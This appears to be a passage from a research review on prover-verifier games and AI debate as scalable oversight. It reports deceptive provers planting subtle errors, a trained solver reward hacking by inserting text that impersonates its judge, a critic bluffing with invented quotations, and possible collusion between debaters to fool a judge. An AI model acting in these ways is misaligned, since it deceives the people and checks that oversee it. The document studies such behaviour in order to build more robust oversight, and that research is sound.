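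One of their examples gives reason for doubt. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total, which is 168. By round 8, the helpful translator gave 42 for yesterday and worked out 126 for today, then wrote "Answer: 168" without showing the addition. The deceptive translator followed the same two steps and wrote "Answer: 126 books". The two solutions differ only in the step that the shorter helpful solution omits, so the reader has to do the addition to tell which answer is right.

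## Does the verifier judge the argument or recognise its author?

Training a verifier with two provers gives it an easy way to judge solutions without checking them. Most helpful solutions are right and most deceptive ones are wrong, so a verifier that can identify which prover wrote a solution can usually decide correctly whether to accept it. An author cue is a feature of style or format that reveals the author but doesn't itself show whether the solution is correct.

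Suppose each prover writes 100 solutions, and 95 of the helpful prover's are right and 95 of the deceptive prover's are wrong. Only the helpful prover numbers its steps. One verifier accepts every solution with numbered steps and rejects the rest. Another ignores the format, checks the working, and judges 85% of each prover's solutions correctly.

| | Accuracy from format alone | Accuracy from checking |
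|---|---|---|
| During training | 95% | 85% |
| After the deceptive prover starts numbering its steps | 50% | 85% |

Half of the 200 solutions are right and half are wrong. Once they all have numbered steps, the verifier that relies on format accepts every one, so it does no better than chance.

A verifier could both check the argument and use the format, but checking would then add little. If the two methods' errors are independent, the best verdict follows the format whenever they disagree, because the format is more reliable in training. Checking would therefore change the verifier's confidence but never its verdict. Learning to check lowers the log loss by 0.27 when there is no format cue, but by only 0.06 when the verifier already uses the format.

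*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes the same problem in ordinary classifiers. Once a shortcut fits most of the examples, the loss on them flattens and leaves little signal for learning the real feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that networks can also prefer a feature that is easy to extract over one that predicts better. A verifier might therefore rely on style even when checking the argument would be more accurate.

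### A benchmark that a model solved by style

*SWAG* (2018), an older language benchmark, shows how well a model can score by recognising authors. It gave models the start of a scene and four possible endings. The right ending was a real caption written by a person, and a language model wrote the three wrong ones. BERT, a language model from the same year, soon chose the right ending 86.7% of the time.

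Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, trained and tested BERT on an older benchmark without showing it the start of each scene, only the possible endings. It still scored 74.8%, when guessing would score 25%. With the words of each ending also shuffled, it scored 60.4%. They concluded that BERT had mostly learned to detect stylistic patterns. BERT trained on the older benchmark scored only 34.6% on a new one, which had wrong endings from a better generator. However, the new benchmark also covered new topics, and its makers had selected endings that were hard for BERT.

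In the original benchmark's tests for this problem, the best model that saw only the endings scored 43.6%, far below BERT's later score. A weak detector can therefore miss most of a cue.

### Can a small model tell the two roles apart?

Kirchner and colleagues ran a similar test in their experiment with school arithmetic. Every 400 training steps, they trained a very small model, called a discriminator, to predict whether the helpful or the deceptive role had written a solution. They scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random helpful solution as more likely to be helpful than a random deceptive one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

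The small model's AUC for separating the helpful and deceptive roles was close to 1 by the end of the first round, but stayed close to 0.5 throughout the last round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that once such a small model can separate the roles, new solutions no longer make the verifier more robust, because the verifier can learn to recognise their format instead of their errors.

The fall in AUC is encouraging, but it could partly be a result of the verifier's robustness rather than a cause. In later rounds, the deceptive prover took longer to start giving wrong answers, and while both roles are writing mostly right solutions, there may be little to tell them apart. A larger discriminator might also have found cues that the very small one missed.

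### How the reward can push the styles apart

The roles did not become harder to separate under every reward. The main experiment's reward put convincing the verifier first. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a correctness-gated reward, which equals the verifier's score if the solution fits the role and −2 if it doesn't. These invented scores show the difference for the deceptive role:

| Deceptive prover's solution | Verifier's score (average 0) | Reward with convincing first | Correctness-gated reward |
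|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.6 | −0.6 | −2 |
| Subtly wrong | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Crudely wrong | −1.0 | −1 | −1 |

Both rewards favour subtle errors. But if the prover hasn't found one yet, the correctness-gated reward encourages it to replace correct solutions with crude wrong ones, while the other reward discourages this.

The results fit this pattern. Under the correctness-gated reward, the deceptive prover's accuracy fell quickly and its solutions became convincing more slowly. The discriminator could easily tell the roles apart throughout training. The number of steps the deceptive prover needed to succeed fell from round 1 to round 3 and rose only from round 5, so the verifier did not become steadily more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles quickly settled into distinct styles, so the verifier could rely on style instead of checking the solutions.

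The correctness-gated reward did worse even though it comes closer to meeting the conditions of their equilibrium theorem.

The comparison doesn't prove that author cues caused the difference. Kirchner and colleagues tuned the verifier's training pool for the other reward, and they acknowledge that the correctness-gated version might have needed different settings or more rounds. A direct test would keep the reward the same and change only how easily the verifier could recognise the author.

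### Balancing right and wrong solutions for each role

This explanation can hold even though the verifier's training pool in Kirchner and colleagues' work included equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each earlier round's prover. Each prover wrote in both roles, so its format could still differ between them. The 200 solutions in the example above are also half right and half wrong, and the format still predicts correctness 95% of the time.

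The researchers don't report balancing right and wrong solutions within each role. Doing so would have kept the role from predicting correctness in the training pool, but they report that it strongly did. Their ranking loss doesn't remove the problem. If it compared randomly chosen right and wrong solutions from the example, about 90% of the pairs would contain a right solution from the helpful prover and a wrong one from the deceptive prover.

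An overall balance of correct and wrong solutions is still useful because it can keep the verifier from defaulting to one label. In *Critique to Verify* (2025), a verifier trained on about 75% wrong solutions labelled nearly everything false, and an even split fixed this.

Removing the author cue requires a pool with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each role, so that guessing correctness from the format works only half the time. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) calls this approach group-balancing and notes that it requires group labels, which are often unavailable. They are available in two-prover training because the training program assigns the roles.

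The difficulty is finding enough of the rarer solutions. The example has only five wrong solutions from the helpful prover and five right ones from the deceptive prover, so keeping equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each would leave 20 of the 200. Collecting 100 wrong solutions from the helpful prover would take about 2,000 attempts. Giving the rare solutions more weight avoids the extra sampling, but the verifier may then memorise them.

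Balancing also can't remove a cue that appears only when the deceptive prover is wrong. In one of Kim and Lee's examples, an untrained deceptive prover gave a wrong answer and added that the verifier would be "absolutely convinced". If the prover makes such remarks only about wrong answers, the verifier can still use them to identify wrong answers after balancing.

One synthetic experiment suggests that balancing can be harmful. In *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), models had to tell whether the sum of a list of numbers was odd or even, and they could use the largest number as a shortcut. Models were more likely to learn the real rule when the shortcut worked on 90% of examples than when it worked on 50%, but only if they had enough capacity. The proposed explanation is that examples the shortcut solves soon stop affecting training, so the model learns from the exceptions. It is unclear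 whether this would apply to language or to a deliberately small verifier.

### Pairs that differ only in the error

Another remedy is to show the verifier two versions of the same solution, one correct and one with an error added. Since the style is the same, only the error distinguishes them. The trained error-planters described earlier produce such pairs.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had people edit texts to change their correct label while changing as little else as possible. Classifiers trained only on the original texts failed on the edited ones, and vice versa. Classifiers trained on both did almost as well on each set as those trained on that set alone, and relied less on irrelevant features such as a film's genre.

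The pairs need to cover many kinds of error. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) shows that if the edits change only some of the features that matter, a model can learn to treat the others as irrelevant. In some conditions, it does worse than a model trained without edited examples. A verifier trained on pairs with only arithmetic errors might therefore give less weight to whether a solution has misread the question.

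Ordinary data cleaning can also break up the pairs. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) uses data in which the same claim appears with one piece of evidence that supports it and another that refutes it. Removing repeated claims would cut the 16,000 training examples to 7,987 and eliminate this contrast.

### Letting the deceptive prover write second

The order in which the provers write also affects how much their styles differ. *Prover-Verifier Games for AI Control*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that a verifier can rely on style when both provers write at the same time, but can't rely on style alone when the deceptive prover sees the helpful prover's solution before writing.

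In Kim and Lee's version of the game, both roles rewrite the same draft without seeing each other's work, which may reduce the differences in style. Recognising the author is also less useful in their experiment, because the model that wrote the drafts was right on only 57% of the test problems and the helpful role kept its answers. If the deceptive role is always wrong, knowing the author gives the correct verdict about 78% of the time. With drafts that are 95% right, this would rise to 97.5%, so improving the helpful prover can increase the incentive to judge by author.

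If the verifier sees both solutions together and the deceptive one always appears second, the verifier can identify its author by position. Showing the solutions in random order, or one at a time, avoids this.

Debate experiments differ on how much speaking order affects judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges chose correctly 63% of the time when the side arguing for the truth spoke first, but 41% when it spoke second. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) has both sides speak simultaneously because earlier work found a bias towards the second speaker. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found no significant difference between simultaneous and sequential turns.

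An evaluator can check a particular debate by reversing the order of the two sides. If this substantially changes how well they do, the debate is probably not tracking the truth, according to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019).

### Testing a trained verifier for author cues

The simplest test is to report the verifier's acceptance rate separately for right and wrong solutions from each prover. The two verifiers in the opening example would look very different:

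| | Helpful, right | Helpful, wrong | Deceptive, right | Deceptive, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts by format | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Accepts by checking | 85% | 15% | 85% | 15% |

A discriminator can show whether a cue is available to the verifier. It should be at least as capable as the verifier and should compare right solutions only with right ones and wrong solutions only with wrong ones. If right and wrong solutions were mixed, a discriminator could identify the author 95% of the time in the example by solving the problems and ignoring style.

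Matched pairs give a stricter test of the verifier. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* measures pair accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the model judges both members correctly. A verifier that relied on format would give both members of a pair the same verdict and score zero, despite judging half of the individual solutions correctly. The checker in the example would score about 72% if its errors were independent.

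Another useful test is to hide the question from the verifier. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) used models that score solutions to pick the best candidate. With 16 candidates per problem, one model's picks were right 66.5% of the time with the question and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% for a single solution. This doesn't prove that the model ignored the question, since solutions often repeat the relevant facts, and changing the numbers in the question did affect its scores. A better test would use solutions whose only error is a misreading of the question, because a verifier can't detect that error without the question.

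An evaluator can also have an outside model rewrite every solution in one style, confirm that the rewriting hasn't added or fixed any errors, and see whether the verdicts change. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, studied models that judged their own answers against those of other models. A judge was more likely to prefer its own wrong answer if it recognised the answer as its own (a correlation of 0.63). Replacing two words in the judge's answer with synonyms reduced this preference.

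But when the judge rewrote the other model's answer in its own style, its preference for its own answer grew stronger. Mahbub and Feng conclude that with the difference in style gone, the judge favoured the answer it agreed with. So an incorrect verdict that persists after rewriting may come from a mistaken belief rather than from cues about who wrote the answer. The size of self-preference is also disputed. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) applies a correction that reduces the estimate for one model on maths problems from 29.4% to 4.4%.

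Finally, an evaluator can test the verifier on authors it never saw in training. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) does this for models that check translations of ordinary language into formal logic. One model's AUC fell from 0.76 on familiar data to between 0.51 and 0.58 on six collections in other formal styles. The best model stayed above 0.8 on five of the six.

A lower score on new authors doesn't mean that the verifier relied on recognising the old ones. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained a model to write tests that reject faulty software repairs. Its tests rejected 91% of faulty repairs made with familiar kinds of error, but only 74% of those that other systems had produced naturally. Before training, the same model's rejection rate also fell, from 72% to 51%, so the natural errors were probably just harder to catch. Without that comparison,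 the drop could be mistaken for evidence that the model relied on recognising authors.

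## Does it help to see both sides at once?

Most of the verifiers described so far read one unlabelled argument at a time, as in consultancy. In a debate, the judge hears two provers defend opposing answers, so each prover has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

Judges usually do better with debate than with consultancy. Debate's advantage over letting the judge work alone is less clear. Most of the experiments also keep the judge fixed, so they don't measure how much a judge can learn from debate.

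### Training a solver against a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the most ambitious recent experiment, used competition-style maths problems and trained the debaters but not the judge. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model's verdicts supply the reward. Reward hacking means earning that reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes. The solver was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 66% of the problems itself.

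In the baseline, a role called Alice writes a solution and the judge decides whether her final answer is right. In the debate version, Bob reads the solution and criticises it before the judge decides. One model plays both roles. The judge votes eight times. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour and Bob's is the rest, so if six votes go to Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25. Neither version used the recorded answers for training. A third version did, to show roughly how well the solver could do with a perfect judge.

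| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads Alice's solution and Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Recorded answers | 77.3% |

Bob's critiques closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows, or only two percentage points. Bob made a larger difference after accuracy peaked. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training she was doing this about 90% of the time. The judge's written responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With Bob, accuracy stayed close to its peak. This matters because a developer with no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

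Showing the judge two texts was not enough to produce this benefit. When Kenton and colleagues had the judge compare two separately written solutions, Alice learned to exploit the judge even faster than in the baseline. The benefit apparently required an opponent with a reason to attack Alice's solution.

Bob exploited the judge too. His usual prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward was higher whenever the judge rejected one, and late in training he rarely conceded. Some of his objections identified steps that Alice had skipped, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew long and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also left him less room to explain a subtle error.

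Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob now often bluffed, even inventing quotations, and easily swayed the judge. Letting Alice reply to him raised her accuracy to nearly what it had been with the normal judge and no reply.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that Bob may lie, because after training the developer keeps only Alice's first solution from the debate. That is reasonable when the aim is a better solver, but less reassuring for a verifier that has to keep checking answers, because a critic may persuade it to reject a right one.

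Evidence conflicts on whether the critic needs training at all. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, simulated debate training in 2026 without changing any weights. For each problem, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model, acting as judge, scored the debates, and the researchers imitated a stronger player by favouring whichever of its outputs scored best. On coding problems, favouring the solutions that the judge scored highest lowered accuracy when the judge saw only the solution. Adding a critique reversed this, but favouring the most effective critiques made no measurable difference.

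By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice was no better than having no critic. One possible reason is that full training gives Alice much longer to find arguments that an unchanging critic misses. Arcadia's main test also covered only 28 questions, and the group says it can't rule out small benefits from a stronger critic.

Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect the results differed because the problems in that experiment were too easy for the solver, so Wells and colleagues had to restrict its reasoning. In both experiments, the solver improved even though the critic was often dishonest.

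### Why a second prover might help

These experiments are based on the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. The game is zero-sum between two agents, so if lying is harder than refuting a lie, the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

A debate can stay short because it follows only one line of argument. A full case for an answer might branch into thousands of points and counterpoints, but the opponent needs to pursue only the weakest point. An agent that abandons its line of argument for another concedes the debate.

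Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to show how much this could achieve. Suppose that the judge is a procedure H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The problems it can decide depend on what it hears about a question q:

- With no help, it computes H(q) and can decide the problems in the class P.
- With one message x from a prover, it can decide problems in NP, where the answer is yes if some x makes H(q, x) accept.
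- With a message x from Alice and a reply y from Bob, the answer is yes if Alice has some x that makes H(q, x, y) accept, whatever y Bob chooses.
- With a number of turns that can grow polynomially with the question's length, it can decide every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

They give the example of counting primes. In a small version with invented claims, Alice says that there are seven primes below 16, but there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split each disputed range in half and say how many primes are in each part, and Bob then picks the half she has lied about.

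| Disputed range | Alice's total | Alice's split | Bob's challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 14 is not prime, 15 is | 15 |

The judge only has to check the additions and notice that 15 is 3 times 5. If a total is wrong, at least one of its parts must be wrong, so Alice can't avoid being caught. For a range of about a billion numbers, Bob would need only 30 challenges. But he has to know which half contains the lie, and the theory assumes he has enough computing power to find out.

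A verifier can also reach PSPACE with a single prover if it can question that prover over many rounds, as Hammond and Adam-Day note. But the verifier in the graph example at the start needed a cleverly designed random test, while in the prime example Bob finds the error. A second prover therefore saves the verifier from having to think of the right questions.

Theorists studied a similar arrangement, called refereed games, long before AI debate. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) describes a version in which one prover is always honest, the other is always dishonest, and the verifier has to work out which to believe. Chandra and Stockmeyer showed that such games can decide every problem in PSPACE. Feige and Kilian showed that with polynomially many rounds they can decide exactly the problems in EXP, those solvable in exponential time.

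*Refereed Learning* (2025) uses a simple method that shows why one honest prover helps so much. Whenever the verifier needs a fact that is hard to look up, it asks both provers. If they agree, it uses their answer. The first time they disagree, it looks up the fact itself, and from then on it trusts only the prover who was right. The verifier therefore never needs more than one lookup, however many facts it uses. But if both provers tell the same lie, the verifier accepts it without checking. Brown-Cohen and Kenton raise the same concern about debate, since two models that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge.

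*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, examines a related question about parties who have a stake in a decision and can withhold facts but can't make false claims. A well-informed, sceptical decision-maker may need to hear from only one of them, because a party's silence on a point suggests that the truth is unfavourable to it. A less sophisticated decision-maker can still do well by hearing several parties if their interests are sufficiently opposed, because one party will want to reveal what another leaves out.

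In the 2018 debate experiment, neither agent could make up evidence. The two agents argued about the identity of a handwritten digit by revealing real pixels to a classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, and with four, from 48.2% to 85.2%. Language models, however, can make false statements. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even true evidence can mislead, because its framing affects how people interpret it.

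### Human debaters and hidden stories

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate with people and compared it with consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their 19 participants, mostly members of New York University's debate team, argued about the plots of science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software had confirmed were genuine. In consultancy, a single participant or model defended one answer, which was wrong half the time, and had twice as much space per round as a debater.

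The judges were people, so nobody trained them as one would train a model, but they saw the right answer after each session and could learn from their mistakes.

| Who argued | Judge's accuracy, one side | Judge's accuracy, both sides |
|---|---|---|
| People | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |

The difference was significant between the human conditions (p = 0.04) but not between the GPT-4 conditions. Consultancy worked better with GPT-4 than with human consultants largely because GPT-4 was less convincing when it defended wrong answers. In those cases the judge was right 87% of the time, compared with 60% for human consultants. Today's models are much more capable, so the GPT-4 result is weak evidence of how well consultancy would work now.

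Opposition may have helped because a debater can reveal evidence that a dishonest consultant would withhold. In 52% of the consultancies that the judge got wrong, a dishonest consultant had withheld the key evidence. In the debates that the judge got wrong, however, the honest debater had failed to use the evidence well in 46%, and the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 38%.

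Part of the ten-point gain may come from comparing two arguments. Suppose a judge forms an impression of how sound each argument is, with independent random errors that follow a bell curve. If the judge is right 74% of the time after hearing one argument, it would be right 82% of the time when picking the better of two, even if neither side replied to the other. This estimate is rough, because the consultants had more space and could answer questions. The experiment had no condition in which two opposing sides argued without replying to each other, so it can't separate the effect of comparison from the effect of refutation.

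Two later experiments on reading comprehension used language models as debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan and colleagues, used people and weaker models as judges, without training the models to judge. According to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of AI persuasion, human judges were right 88% of the time after reading a debate and 60% of the time without one. (The effect on the judges' confidence belongs to the next section.)

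The other experiment, reported by Arnesen, Rein and Michael in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), trained the debaters and raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Training a consultant to persuade the judge did not. The improvement came from better debaters, not from further training of the judge. Radhakrishnan (2023) had also trained debaters on these questions. According to Kenton and colleagues, both projects assigned each debater the wrong answer half the time. Their 2026 experiment let the solver choose its answer, which is closer to how people use these models.

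### When the judge can see everything

In the reading experiments, the debaters had information that the judge could not look up, so even a simple argument could help by quoting a relevant passage. A judge checking a proof or a program, however, already has the whole solution, and the difficulty is understanding it.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by a team that included several researchers from the 2026 training experiment, covered both situations. Its judges ranged from Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5, and none had been trained for debate. They were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task. Judges also did better with debate than when answering alone if they couldn't see the article, but not if they could. On the other tasks, results for debate compared with answering alone were mixed.

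Comparing debate with consultancy can also make debate look better than it is. If a consultant has to defend a randomly assigned answer, it argues for the wrong one half the time. In normal use, a model would usually defend the answer it thinks is right, and a strong model is right more than half the time.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used this fairer comparison in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model proposed and defended a solution. In the debate condition, a critic could agree or disagree with the solution before an untrained, weaker judge decided whether it was right. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't score well by always giving the same verdict.

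| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in judge's score from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

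In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the last two, the critic was not clearly better at this, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without testing them. A gap in size or problem-solving ability was not enough, since the proposer could solve more problems than the judge in all five pairings. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because there were only five pairings.

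Where the critic helped, it mainly improved soundness. The judge accepted wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often, while rejecting right ones at about the same rate. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

This result depends on a critic that is free to agree, because its disagreement is informative only if it sometimes agrees. In the 2026 training experiment, Bob's reward taught him to object to nearly everything, so the fact that he objected carried very little information. That may explain why rebuttals mattered there, at least for the weakened judge, but not in Elasky and colleagues' study.

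People may need the second side more than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy did not change accuracy significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

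Even after a debate, the human judges did only slightly better than a coin toss. The AI judges were much more accurate to begin with. With debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068). When the researchers weighted the human judges' votes, the group did better than individuals, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Groups of AI judges did not improve significantly.

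*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a more consistent advantage on factual claims. Debate beat consultancy for all five kinds of judge in the study, including people, ordinary language models and models that imitated particular people.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two provers work together, rather than as opponents, to reduce a complex disagreement to simpler points that the judge can check. The method raised judge accuracy by 12.9% on average, and by as much as 27.5% in some conditions. Its advantage was clearest when the judge was much weaker than the provers, which is when an adversarial exchange is hardest for the judge.

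### When the verifier learns too

Hammond and Adam-Day's code-checking experiment is the most relevant to training a verifier, because both sides learned. Its two most successful games, neither of them a debate, beat a verifier trained alone by about 11%. In one, the verifier questioned a single prover over several turns. In the other, it questioned two provers with the same goal separately, so it could compare their answers.

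Debate produced a smaller gain, partly because its verifier, like the lone verifier, came to reject too many correct programs. Training only on exchanges with a correct verdict worsened an early tendency to reject.

Suppose a cautious verifier sees 50 correct programs and 50 faulty ones, and accepts ten of the correct ones and two of the faulty ones (these numbers are invented). The training data then contains ten correct acceptances and 48 correct rejections, so 83% of the examples are rejections. After another round of training, the verifier will probably accept even less often.

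Replacing some of the verdicts with the true label greatly reduced this problem. Besides average accuracy, Hammond and Adam-Day measured how many programs the verifier got wrong in all ten of its attempts. This is a stand-in for worst-case loss, since a deceiver could rely on such programs. Using true labels reduced these consistent failures for every game, and debate did particularly well. The training method, rather than hearing opposing arguments, therefore caused at least part of the earlier result.

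A smaller experiment shows that a second side can hinder the verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day trained verifiers to tell whether two graphs were the same. A verifier that could question one prover became nearly perfect, but debate brought no improvement. In this task, the verifier can simply pick a point in one graph and ask the prover to find its match in the other. This test was harder for the verifier to learn with more than one prover. When a task has a good question to ask, learning to ask it can help a verifier more than hearing an argument.

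### A flaw that neither side can find

Debate theory assumes that an honest debater can find the flaw in a dishonest argument. *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's 2020 report on debates between people, describes how this can fail. In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many parts so that one part must be wrong but nobody can tell which.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example in which a number is the product of two huge primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know this, but Alice claims that it is. She divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and says that each range contains no factor. At least one of these statements is false, but finding out which would require factoring the number, and RSA encryption is secure because that is so hard. Bob has to choose a range more or less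 at random. If he picks one that doesn't contain a factor, Alice's statement about it is true and he loses.

The judge can't solve this by siding with Bob whenever he says there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long and correct argument.

One response is to give up the step-by-step narrowing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) introduces a protocol in which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check. For a large program, this would mean documenting how and why every part works.

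Prover-estimator debate, which the same three researchers introduced in 2025, keeps the narrowing but changes Bob's job. He no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true.
3. Alice picks a claim whose estimate she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

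Alice gains if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she is wrong, in proportion to the size of the error. Suppose she makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. This averages to zero, so she gains nothing by hiding the flaw from both players.

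Even when Alice is honest, Bob can cast a little doubt on every part of her argument, so the protocol works only for arguments that can withstand small doubts. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. For example, suppose two-thirds of studies show that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that claim, so ρ is 4. A proof with ten steps that must all be right has a ρ of 10, since a 1% doubt about each step can add up to a 10% doubt about the conclusion.

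The main theorem has two parts. If Alice knows the answers to all the smaller claims and her argument is stable, she can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on most questions, where d is the number of times the argument divides. This holds against any Bob. If she is dishonest, there is a Bob with not much more computing power than hers who can limit her average payoff to

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

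Here η is a margin that Bob can shrink by doing more computation. The first version of the theorem had an error in its definition of stability, which three additional authors found and fixed for a July 2026 revision.

The guaranteed payoff can be very small. With three levels, it is 1/256 for arguments as stable as the drug example, but 1/10,000 when each level has ten parts that must all be right. η has to be smaller than this payoff for the limit on a dishonest Alice to be meaningful, and the bound on Bob's computation grows with 1/η². The method is therefore best suited to conclusions that rest on many overlapping pieces of evidence. If a correct argument depends on every step in a long chain of reasoning, and Alice can't find a more stable argument, the protocol rejects it, which protects soundness but reduces completeness.

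## How do the mix and strength of provers change the verifier's confidence?

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator, Bob, gives a probability that each claim is true. Many verifiers in prover-verifier games also output a number rather than just a verdict. How much people can trust that number depends on how many deceptive arguments the verifier was trained on, how good those arguments were, and whether either of these changes once the verifier is in use.

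### When the mix makes no difference

The mix has no effect when the verifier is perfect. The verifier's loss puts a weight of γ, the mixing ratio, on deceptive arguments and 1 − γ on helpful ones. Neither part of the loss can be negative, so if γ is strictly between 0 and 1, the total is zero only when both parts are zero. A verifier that can reach zero loss therefore has the same set of perfect rules to choose from whether 1% or 99% of the arguments are deceptive. The provers' rewards don't contain γ, so their best responses stay the same too. Kirchner and colleagues prove their equilibrium theorem for equal weights, but their proof works for any positive weights, as does the similar proof by Kim and Lee.

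The mix of provers starts to matter when the verifier can't avoid every error. If it can't distinguish a right solution from a wrong one, it has to give both the same score, and the best score depends on how often each occurs.

### The confidence that minimises the loss

Take all the arguments that look alike to the verifier. Suppose the right ones have a total weight of R in training and the wrong ones W. If the verifier gives them all the probability v, its log loss, also called cross-entropy, is

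−R ln v − W ln(1 − v)

The slope, −R/v + W/(1 − v), is zero when v = R / (R + W). The verifier therefore does best when v equals the share of these arguments that are right. This makes it calibrated, but only for the mix it trained on.

For a simple model with two provers, suppose the verifier can only see whether an argument passes its checks. Let h be the share of the helpful prover's answers that are right, and assume that the deceptive prover's answers are always wrong. Arguments pass at rate a if they are helpful and right, b if they are helpful and wrong, and d if they are deceptive. The best confidence in a passing argument is then

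v = (1 − γ)ha / [(1 − γ)ha + (1 − γ)(1 − h)b + γd]

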